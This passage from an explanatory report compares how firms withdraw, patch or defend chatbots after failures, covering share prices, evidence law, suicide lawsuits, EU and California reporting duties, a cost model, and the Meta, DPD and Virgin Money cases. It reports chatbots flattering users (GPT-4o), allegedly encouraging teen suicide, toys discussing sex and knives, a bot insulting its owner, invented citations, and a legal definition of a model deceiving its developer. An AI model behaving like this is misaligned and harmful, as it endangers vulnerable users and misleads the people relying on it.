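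Investors may have been right to treat a prompt recall as a sign of a serious defect, since a firm that knows its product is dangerous has more reason to hurry. The worse losses after prompt recalls could therefore come from the defect and not from the speed of the recall. Any comparison of chatbots would have the same problem. Microsoft, for example, may have withdrawn Tay partly because its posts were so bad.

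Later research over a longer period was more encouraging. According to Texas A&M (2017), Yan Liu and Venkatesh Shankar found that shareholders lost less in the long term when firms started recalls voluntarily and tried to put things right afterwards. Brand advertising also reduced the losses, while promotional advertising increased them. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* reports an analysis of 280 recalls. The university described this as contradicting earlier advice, but both the earlier and later findings can be true. Investors may sell when a recall suggests bad news, and later come to value a firm that dealt with the problem properly.

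Neither finding applies easily to chatbots. A manufacturer that recalls a product has to trace the items it sold and repair, replace or refund them. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o without collecting anything from customers. Investors therefore have less reason to read a quick patch as a sign of large costs. Withdrawing a chatbot is closer to a recall, but even then the firm's main loss is usually future use of the chatbot.

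### AI failures and share prices

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. Shares fell more at small firms than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. The study grouped failures by industry, firm size, date and type, but not by the firm's response, so it cannot show whether investors prefer withdrawal, repair or defence.

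*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger effect, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at American financial companies. The study covered only five firms, so a collapse in one firm's share price could account for most of that average.

News coverage probably affects the loss too. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) analysed 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found that investors reacted more strongly when influential media carried the story, particularly if the incident was severe. If the same is true of chatbots, a firm may lose more from an insult that makes the front page than from bad advice that few people hear about.

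The overall cost of AI failures is unknown. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any consistent system for recording incidents, and notes that companies describe AI risks only in general terms in their public filings. The tribunal's award against Air Canada is one of the few exact figures in the cases compared here, and it excludes the cost of bad publicity.

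### Alphabet's two falls

The most widely quoted figures are for Google's parent company, Alphabet. On February 8, 2023, its shares fell by as much as 9% and it lost about $100 billion in market value. An advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, had misidentified the telescope that took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) focused mainly on this mistake, as did many other reports.

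Investors had other reasons to sell that day. RTÉ also mentioned a Google event that "failed to dazzle" and fears that the company was falling behind Microsoft, which had announced the new Bing the day before. The shares had risen by 15% since the start of the year, so some investors may have been taking profits. Bard was not yet open to the public, so Google had no chatbot in use to withdraw, patch or defend. The fall is therefore poor evidence of how investors react to any of the three responses.

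The second fall did follow a withdrawal. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22, 2024. By the following week, Alphabet's shares had lost 5.4%, or about $97 billion, according to Dow Jones figures in DP Tribune's *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Over the same days, the S&P 500 fell by 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite by 0.6%. Subtracting either index's fall leaves a drop of about 5 percentage points. This is a crude event study, since it assumes that Alphabet's shares normally move exactly with the market and that nothing else affected them that week.

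Much of the drop came on the Monday, four days after the pause, when the shares fell by as much as 4.4%. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* linked this to worries about Google's search business. It quoted Ben Reitzes, an analyst who had long expected AI to change how people search and warned that they might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI". Investors could have been reacting to the strange pictures, to the pause, or to what both suggested about Google's ability to compete. They might have sold just as many shares if Google had left the feature on.

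### Damage and benefit to other firms

A failure can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that this depends on how easily people connect another company with the one that failed, and on whether the failure looks like a sign of a wider problem. People might connect two companies because both are airlines or both advertise their use of AI. They think AI failures are especially likely to spill over because people regard AI systems as much more alike than employees are.

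Wang and Laufer's argument is plausible, but they illustrate it with cases rather than test it, and one of the cases is wrong. They write that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox fell after an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi, but neither company was publicly traded, since Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon. The study of five financial firms did measure spillover, and found that the rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

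A chatbot's mistake can also benefit a rival. iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad* reported that Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% while Alphabet's were falling after the Bard advertisement, then gave up some of the increase. Investors may have seen the two companies as competitors for the same business rather than as users of the same unreliable technology. But Microsoft had just launched its own chatbot, so its shares might have risen anyway.

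Wang and Laufer advise companies to explain how they differ from the one in trouble, and to back this up with technical documents or outside endorsements. After a privacy breach at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, Bank of America said it had never been a client.

Such a claim is risky when rivals buy the same parts. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) describe how General Motors offered incentives to Toyota owners after Toyota recalled cars with a faulty accelerator pedal, although some of General Motors' own brands used the same pedal. Chatbot deployers can easily end up in the same position. A car dealer who advertised a safer chatbot after the Watsonville prank could have been using the same OpenAI model, or even the same Fullpath product.

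## How do courts, regulators and retailers change the choice?

Customers and investors react to what they hear about a failure. A court can make the firm hand over its records and compensate the people it harmed, and a government can order the firm to switch off a model. These powers influence what firms say about a faulty chatbot as well as what they do with it.

### Does a repair admit fault?

In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually stops a victim's lawyer from arguing that a firm must have been at fault because it patched its chatbot after the harm. The rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. A plaintiff cannot use such a measure to prove negligence, other blameworthy conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

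Without the rule, a firm might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would strengthen a lawsuit. Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, also mention hindsight bias as a justification. Jurors who hear about a repair may conclude that the danger was obvious all along.

Despite this protection, a court may admit the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness. If the firm disputes that it owned or controlled something, or that a precaution was feasible, the court may also admit the repair to prove that point. Crushendo's study guide, *FRE 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, gives the example of a shop that puts down non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer cannot use the mats to show that the shop was negligent, but can bring them up to contradict a manager who testifies that mats were not feasible.

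When a developer, a vendor and a deployer share a chatbot, who controlled it is likely to be in dispute. If a deployer tells the court that only the developer could have changed the chatbot's answers, but the deployer rewrote the system prompt the day after the accident, the plaintiff could use that edit to show that the deployer could change them too. According to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the judge may still exclude the evidence under another rule if the risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

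Judges interpret "measure" differently because the rule never defines it, as McQuillan (2023) points out in *Limiting Limited Liability*. A new filter is plainly a measure, but an investigation into why the old one failed may not be. Many federal courts exclude evidence of the repair but admit the investigation that led to it.

A public post-mortem can create more legal risk for a firm than the patch it explains. OpenAI's second post about the flattering GPT-4o update disclosed that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off" before release. That disclosure is more useful to a plaintiff than the rollback because it concerns what the company knew beforehand. Even if a judge kept the post from the jury, the plaintiff's lawyers could use it to decide which records to request and whom to question. Microsoft may have considered this risk when it declined to explain its "critical oversight"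 with Tay, but there is no evidence either way.

Rule 407 also suits chatbots poorly because it protects only repairs made after the plaintiff's injury. A developer may change a chatbot every few weeks, and the chatbot may harm different people at different times. If the developer releases a patch in May, the rule covers that patch in a suit over an April injury but not in one over a June injury. The person hurt in June can use the patch to argue that the company already knew of the danger.

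States have their own versions of the federal rule. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence has nearly the same wording, but adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer is admissible to prove the defect. California's version is narrower. It bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. The judges doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place to win one case, since it would then face many more lawsuits. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides are in California's courts.

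Apologizing does not always increase a firm's legal liability. In British Columbia, where Air Canada lost its case, a statute prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. American states generally give apologies less protection, and many protect an expression of sympathy but not the words "it was our fault".

OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft all changed their chatbots within days of at least one public failure, so there is little sign that fear of admitting fault stopped the large developers from patching. Legal caution could more easily explain why some of them said so little about the cause.

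### Fighting over a small claim

A firm may spend more fighting a claim than the customer is asking for because it wants to deter other claims. Suppose a chatbot gave 1,000 people the same wrong advice and each lost C$650. Compensating them all would cost C$650,000, so spending C$20,000 to defeat the first claim could make sense if it discouraged the rest. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that organisations that are often in court can use a more selective version of this strategy, settling the cases they expect to lose and fighting those likely to produce a favourable rule.

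By that reasoning, Air Canada should have settled with Jake Moffatt. The case was before a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, so a win would have had little lasting value for the airline. A loss would produce a published decision that journalists and lawyers could quote, which a quiet refund would have avoided.

Legislators can also rule out a defence. Under a California law in force since January 2026, any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

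### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Legal claims over a death put far more at stake. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented or imitated characters. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had intimate conversations with her son that amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

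In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. She made no finding about what caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. She declined to hold, for the time being, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. She also allowed product liability claims about the design of the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is easy to classify as design, but the character's words are harder to classify because the company's training and instructions shape them too.

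The company now might have to open its records and go to trial. In October 2025 it announced that from November 25 people under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and later to less. The company withdrew its central feature from minors but kept it for adults. Its stated reasons included questions from regulators and recent news reports.

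In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, though lawyers can cite it. A company might settle at that point because it feared a worse precedent or because it was running out of money.

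On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so lawsuits may not have been the only cause.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that its financial problems began before Garcia sued in October 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Legal costs made the shortfall worse, according to the company, but it would have needed new money even without them.

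It is also unclear how much the service lost by restricting minors. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). That is about a tenth, but teenagers may have used the service more than adults did, and some presumably lied about their age.

The chatbot stayed online throughout. The company had said it would wind down the platform if nobody made a workable offer. Before the auction, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, which was formed in November and is backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer intends to keep the service running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai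 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

### OpenAI and the Raine case

OpenAI has so far fought the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against it and Sam Altman in August 2025. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself that April. In their complaint, quoted by TechSpot, his parents call ChatGPT a defective product that gave a minor "detailed suicide instructions". They also accuse the company of putting profit before children's safety and failing to warn parents. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

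In November 2025 OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "improper use" of ChatGPT and said he had broken its terms of service.

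Those 100 messages could help either side. They show that a safeguard worked at least some of the time, but a jury might also ask why a service with so many signs of danger kept the conversation going.

OpenAI denied fault in court but also changed the product, introducing parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Evidence rules like Rule 407 exist partly to let a defendant patch a product while defending itself in court.

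A California judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12, while the Wall Street Journal counted 13. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes the Raine case. Coordination lets one judge settle shared legal questions once, but each family still has to prove its own claim.

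By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 cases before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families cannot rely on strict product liability and would have to prove negligence or something similar. California's evidence rule would then stop them from using OpenAI's later patches to prove its negligence. If ChatGPT counts as a product, they could try to use the same patches as evidence of a defect.

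OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for ordinary users in February 2026, but that did not end the lawsuits over the chatbot. *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the original cases as arising from GPT-4o. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he first told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it romanticised death in its replies. If they are right, the danger extended beyond GPT-4o.

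State governments are making a different argument. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. A charge of unfounded safety claims makes it riskier to defend a chatbot, because each public assurance that it is safe can become part of the next complaint. Admitting the chatbot's limits may help a firm against this charge but could hurt it in an injury claim.

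### Investigations and duties to report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. Its inquiries reach material that a firm might hope to keep private, because Rule 407 limits what a plaintiff can use a repair to prove at trial but does not stop an investigator from asking about the repair.

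Some laws require firms to report failures without waiting for a subpoena. As of November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The European and Californian rules cover less than their names suggest:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
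|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

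According to Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents*, the EU's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An insult or a misstated refund policy would rarely qualify, but a suicide might if the chatbot contributed to it.

California's threshold is higher still. Its law defines a critical safety incident, roughly, as a death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the five cases from Tay to MyCity came close to meeting this threshold. From July 2027, a separate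 California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

The EU AI Act also regulates how providers of high-risk systems respond to problems. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under the Act, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The distinction comes from physical goods, where a maker can stop selling an item that thousands of people still have at home, whereas switching off a hosted chatbot's server both stops its supply and ends its use.

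Patching a chatbot quickly can conflict with the Act's reporting rules. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A developer used to editing a system prompt within hours would have to notify them first, or at least preserve the faulty version.

Those duties would not apply to most chatbots in these cases. "High-risk" refers to listed uses, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits, and to AI in certain regulated products. A chatbot that answers questions about fares or cars falls into neither category. The Act originally set the high-risk rules to apply from August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027, for AI in products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states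 agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in products. The duties on the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

Wei and Heim doubt that one reporting system can both penalise firms and help others learn from their failures. A firm that expects a fine has reason to report as little as possible. In American aviation, staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. AI developers mostly have no equivalent. A reporting duty backed by penalties may therefore reveal fewer additional failures than policymakers hope, particularly if the firm decides what counts as serious.

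### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly treats software as a product, which is still an open question in San Francisco, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A passenger who had only overpaid for a ticket, as Moffatt had, could not use it.

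Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it released the product. The new directive removes that defence where the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Developers of hosted chatbots nearly always keep such control, so it becomes legally risky for them to leave a known danger unfixed or to release a patch that creates a new one. A substantial change made through an update also counts as a new release, so a chatbot launched before December 9 can come under the directive later.

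Rule 407 restricts evidence of repairs, but the directive requires judges to consider a recall or other safety intervention when they decide whether a product was defective. Neither that intervention nor the later release of a better version creates a presumption of a defect. Still, a European claimant can cite a withdrawal that an American federal court might keep from the jury. A firm that serves both markets has to consider the less favourable rule before it acts. The directive also gives it a strong reason not to delay, because every further injury brings another claim.

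### When someone else switches it off

In June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the latter released to the public that same month. Access was later restored. In the failures compared earlier, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic never quickly took a whole main model offline by choice. The suspension shows that a developer can do so when it must, so technical difficulty alone does not explain why developers usually remove something smaller.

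A withdrawal ordered by a government reveals much less about what Anthropic would have preferred than a voluntary one would. When a firm withdraws a product voluntarily, its managers have presumably judged that keeping it would do the firm more harm. An order replaces that judgement with the government's and adds a penalty for disobeying. At most, a compelled withdrawal suggests that the firm had not yet found sufficient reason of its own to act, and if the order came quickly, it may not have had time to decide. Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok are similarly poor evidence of xAI's incentives, although the restrictions xAI introduced around the same time may be better evidence of how it responds to pressure.

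Amazon voluntarily removed AI toys from sale, imposing the withdrawal on their manufacturers. The toys are dolls, robots and plush animals that talk to children through a chatbot. In November 2026 the consumer group PIRG reported, for the second year running, that such toys would discuss sex or tell a child how to find knives or light a match. Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News got a plush cat to describe gang rape and executions. On November 23 more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children.

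By December 2 Amazon had removed most of these AI toys, including ones from Miko, Curio and Ropet. The company said brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, quotes a campaigner who said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". AI companions for adults stayed on sale.

The campaigners' letter may not have been decisive, because Amazon faced other pressures in those weeks. eBay also received the letter but had not followed Amazon by December 2. Walmart and Macy's had reportedly made similar moves about two weeks before Amazon, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that a California law will soon ban the sale of these toys for four years.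 Amazon would have had to stop selling them in the most populous state anyway, and it could stop everywhere at little cost because it sells so many other products.

A toy company that depends on one talking robot loses a great deal when Amazon stops selling it. The company might have preferred to patch the chatbot and keep selling the toy. A retailer cannot edit the system prompt or retrain the model, so its main choices are to demand changes or stop selling the toy. Removing the listing does not affect toys that children already own, which keep talking as long as their makers run the servers.

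The company that supplies the model for those toys can cut off the toymaker's access. OpenAI did this to FoloToy after PIRG's tests in November 2025. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, had talked about sex and dangerous household objects. FoloToy suspended sales, then put the bear back on the market within about two weeks.

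## Which circumstances best predict the response?

Governments, retailers and suppliers sometimes switch off a chatbot against its owner's wishes. When the owner still has a choice, the simplest prediction is that it will pick the response it expects to harm it least.

### A simple cost comparison

The expected cost of each response to the firm is roughly:

withdrawal = V × T

patch = F + q × H

defence = D + r × H

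V is the value the firm loses each day the chatbot is offline, and T is the number of days offline. F is the cost of the fix, and D is the cost of the dispute, including lawyers and staff time. H is the cost to the firm of another failure of the same kind. The chance of that failure is q after a patch and r if the firm leaves the chatbot largely as it is. Normally r is larger than q, since otherwise the patch would be pointless. The comparison ignores the damage already done, because the firm bears most of that whatever it does next.

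Suppose a withdrawal would last 30 days. A patch costs $0.2 million and leaves a 20% chance of another failure, while a defence costs $0.1 million and leaves a 60% chance. With these invented numbers, the cheapest response depends on V and H:

| Value lost per day (V) | Firm's loss from another failure (H) | Withdrawal | Patch | Defence | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5 million | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | Patch |
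| $5,000 | $5 million | $0.15 million | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | Withdrawal |
| $100,000 | $0.1 million | $3.0 million | $0.22 million | $0.16 million | Defence |

In the second row, the chatbot is worth so little that the firm can do without it for a month. In the third row, a repeat would barely hurt the firm. Defending the chatbot saves the firm $0.1 million on the fix, and the extra risk adds only $0.04 million to its expected costs.

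A patch is cheaper than a defence when (r − q) × H is larger than F − D. In this example, that happens when another failure would cost the firm more than $250,000. If another failure would cost $5 million, withdrawal is the cheapest response when the chatbot is worth less than $40,000 a day.

H includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose another failure would cost the firm $0.1 million and its users $4.9 million. The firm would still choose a defence, as in the third row. But if everyone's losses were counted, the patch would cost $1.2 million and the defence $3.1 million. Liability law increases H by making the firm pay for some of the harm to others, which can change its choice.

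The length of a withdrawal matters too. A firm that plans to bring the chatbot back usually has to repair it first, so a temporary withdrawal adds to the cost of the patch instead of replacing it. Three days without a chatbot worth $100,000 a day would then cost $0.3 million on top of the $1.2 million patch. The firm also has to decide whether to leave the chatbot running during the repair. A pause is worthwhile if h, the loss the firm expects for each day the fault stays live, is larger than V, the chatbot's daily value. If the chatbot is worth $5,000 a day and the fault is likely to cost $20,000 a day, a four-day pause costs $20,000 and avoids an expected loss of $80,000.

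### What the comparison omits

None of the firms compared here has published estimates of these quantities. Experiments with brand ratings and studies of share prices give only a vague idea of H. The firm may not know much more on the day of a failure, because its engineers may not have found the cause yet.

The average cost of another failure also doesn't show how large the loss could be. If another failure has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $41 million, the average is $5 million, as in the first row of the table. A patch is still the cheapest response on average, but a small firm that could not survive a $41 million loss might sensibly withdraw the chatbot.

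Managers make these decisions, and their interests can differ from the firm's. A manager who championed a chatbot may keep it running to protect a promotion, even if another failure would harm the firm. Another manager, afraid of being blamed for a second scandal, may withdraw a chatbot that the firm would do better to keep.

Pride and politics can have the same effect, as they probably did in New York under Eric Adams. Adding embarrassment to V would make the formula fit, but with enough such additions it would fit any response and predict nothing. A fair test requires estimating V and H from facts available before the firm responded.

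Ethical motives are harder to detect. Managers may withdraw a chatbot because they think it is wrong to mislead people, even if leaving it online would be cheaper. But they may also claim a moral reason for a withdrawal that saves money.

### Two demonstrations by Meta

The formula is based on the five cases from Tay to MyCity, so being able to fit it to them proves little. Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica provide a better test. Meta released both as research demonstrations in 2022, BlenderBot 3 in August and Galactica in November. It kept BlenderBot 3 online but withdrew Galactica.

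BlenderBot 3 was a general chatbot that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on August 5, and within days users were sharing its stranger replies. According to Fortune (2022), one screenshot appeared to show it saying that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also claimed to be a Christian and asked someone for offensive jokes.

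Meta's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), explains why the demonstration was valuable even though it earned nothing. Earlier research had relied mostly on conversations with annotators in controlled settings, and Meta wanted to learn from ordinary people. It planned to train the model on users' feedback, release the improved version and repeat. Meta called the demonstration "part of the research", so it would have missed out on data each day the chatbot was offline.

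Another failure would probably have done Meta little harm. BlenderBot had no paying customers. Users had to accept that it might make untrue or offensive statements, and to promise not to provoke offensive ones. Meta had also developed ways to ignore or give less weight to feedback that looked malicious, which reduced the risk that hostile users would make the model worse. With a high V and a low H, the formula predicts a patch or a defence.

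Meta kept BlenderBot online and defended it. On August 8 Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, wrote that some of the replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary to build better chatbots. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, based on feedback on 260,000 messages from a quarter of the participants. That is about 286 messages. The percentage doesn't measure how bad the worst replies were, and some users may not have flagged replies that offended them.

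Staying online did produce the data Meta wanted. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, by Xu, Ju and colleagues, describes BlenderBot 3x, an updated model trained on conversations and feedback from the demonstration. The researchers also released more than six million utterances from consenting users, roughly ten times as many as in earlier public collections.

Meta's public demo of Galactica was online for three days. Meta had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised its ability to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Its output sounded scientific but was often false and sometimes offensive. Vice reported that some of its citations credited real authors with papers that did not exist, and that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. On November 17 Meta announced that it had "paused the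 demo for now", but it left the models available to researchers.

Meta's closure of the Galactica demonstration partly fits the formula. Meta lost relatively little by closing it because researchers could still use the models. A patch would have been difficult because the false statements came from the way the model wrote in general, so there was no single instruction to delete. Ross Taylor, a member of the Galactica team, wrote that its eight people were overstretched and had released a base model (one without fine-tuning) "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

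But Taylor also wrote that the team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, because their questions would help train later versions. Galactica's demonstration therefore had some of the same research value as BlenderBot's. Meta had no customers to lose in either case, and a low H favours defence. The facts available before November 17 could reasonably have supported either withdrawal or defence.

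A year later, Pineau gave a more ethical reason, telling VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had taken the demonstration down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said people had expected a finished product, while the company had meant to release a research project. Her concern is plausible, because a fake reference can mislead readers who never saw the four disclaimers on Galactica's page.

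The criticism of Galactica may also have upset people at Meta. Yann LeCun, the company's chief scientist, sarcastically asked the critics whether they were happy now that nobody could have fun misusing the model. When Meta made researchers fill in a form to get its next major language model, Llama, he said this was because people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. These remarks don't show how much the hostility influenced the withdrawal.

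OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, but OpenAI had openly described this weakness at launch and kept the chatbot online. ChatGPT's later success does not explain the early decision to keep it running, because OpenAI could not have been sure in the first few days that it would soon become too valuable to close.

### A parcel company and a bank

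In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot could not put him through to a person. According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), he began to play with the chatbot, and at his request it wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD whose shutdown made everyone rejoice. It also swore at him and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Beauchamp posted the exchange on X.

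DPD said an error had occurred after a system update and that it had immediately disabled "the AI element". The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* shows that the company turned off only part of its online support, which also included human operators. By January 22, four days after Beauchamp's post, the chatbot seemed to be back.

Turning off the whole chatbot might have been expensive. Google Cloud's *DPD UK*, a supplier's account, reports that an earlier DPD chatbot handled more than 32% of customer queries. If the 2024 version handled a similar share and staff dealt with the rest, closing it would have given them about 47% more queries. The AI element alone was probably worth much less. Beauchamp's post had also shown readers how to make the chatbot insult its owner, so each day online risked more embarrassment. If h was larger than V, the formula predicts a short, partial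 withdrawal during the repair.

However, the prediction depends on how much the embarrassment mattered to DPD. The poem harmed nobody, and many people who receive DPD parcels cannot easily switch to another delivery company because the shop chooses the carrier. If DPD had judged the financial loss to be negligible, it could have treated the poem as a joke and left the chatbot unchanged.

Rolling back the update might have been even less disruptive than pausing the feature. DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and blamed an update from the day before, so the previous version should have been safe to restore. The company did not explain why it disabled the feature instead, though turning it off may have been quicker. Beauchamp thought DPD had replaced its customer service chat with AI. If the change was that large, DPD may have had no comparable version to restore.

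Virgin Money, a British bank, had an easier decision. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that one of its chatbots had scolded a customer after mistaking the bank's own name for an insult. The bank "promptly removed" the chatbot, an older one that was due for improvement. It had already introduced a newer assistant, Redi, in June 2024. A firm loses little by withdrawing something it was about to change, so the formula correctly predicts the withdrawal. But the bank and an unnamed source described the chatbot as old only after the failure, when the bank had a reason to make the chatbot sound unimportant.

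Across these four cases, the most useful predictor is the value of the part at fault. DPD and Virgin Money could spare what they switched off, and Meta needed BlenderBot's conversations for its research. Galactica fits this pattern less well. The formula is worse at predicting whether a firm will patch or defend, because that choice depends on H, q and r, which outsiders can hardly estimate. Meta did some of both with BlenderBot, defending it in public while collecting data for a better version.

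### Official responses in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers many more cases than the handful of famous ones, which cannot show how often firms choose each response. It is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, about events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on the accident records that have helped make flying safer.

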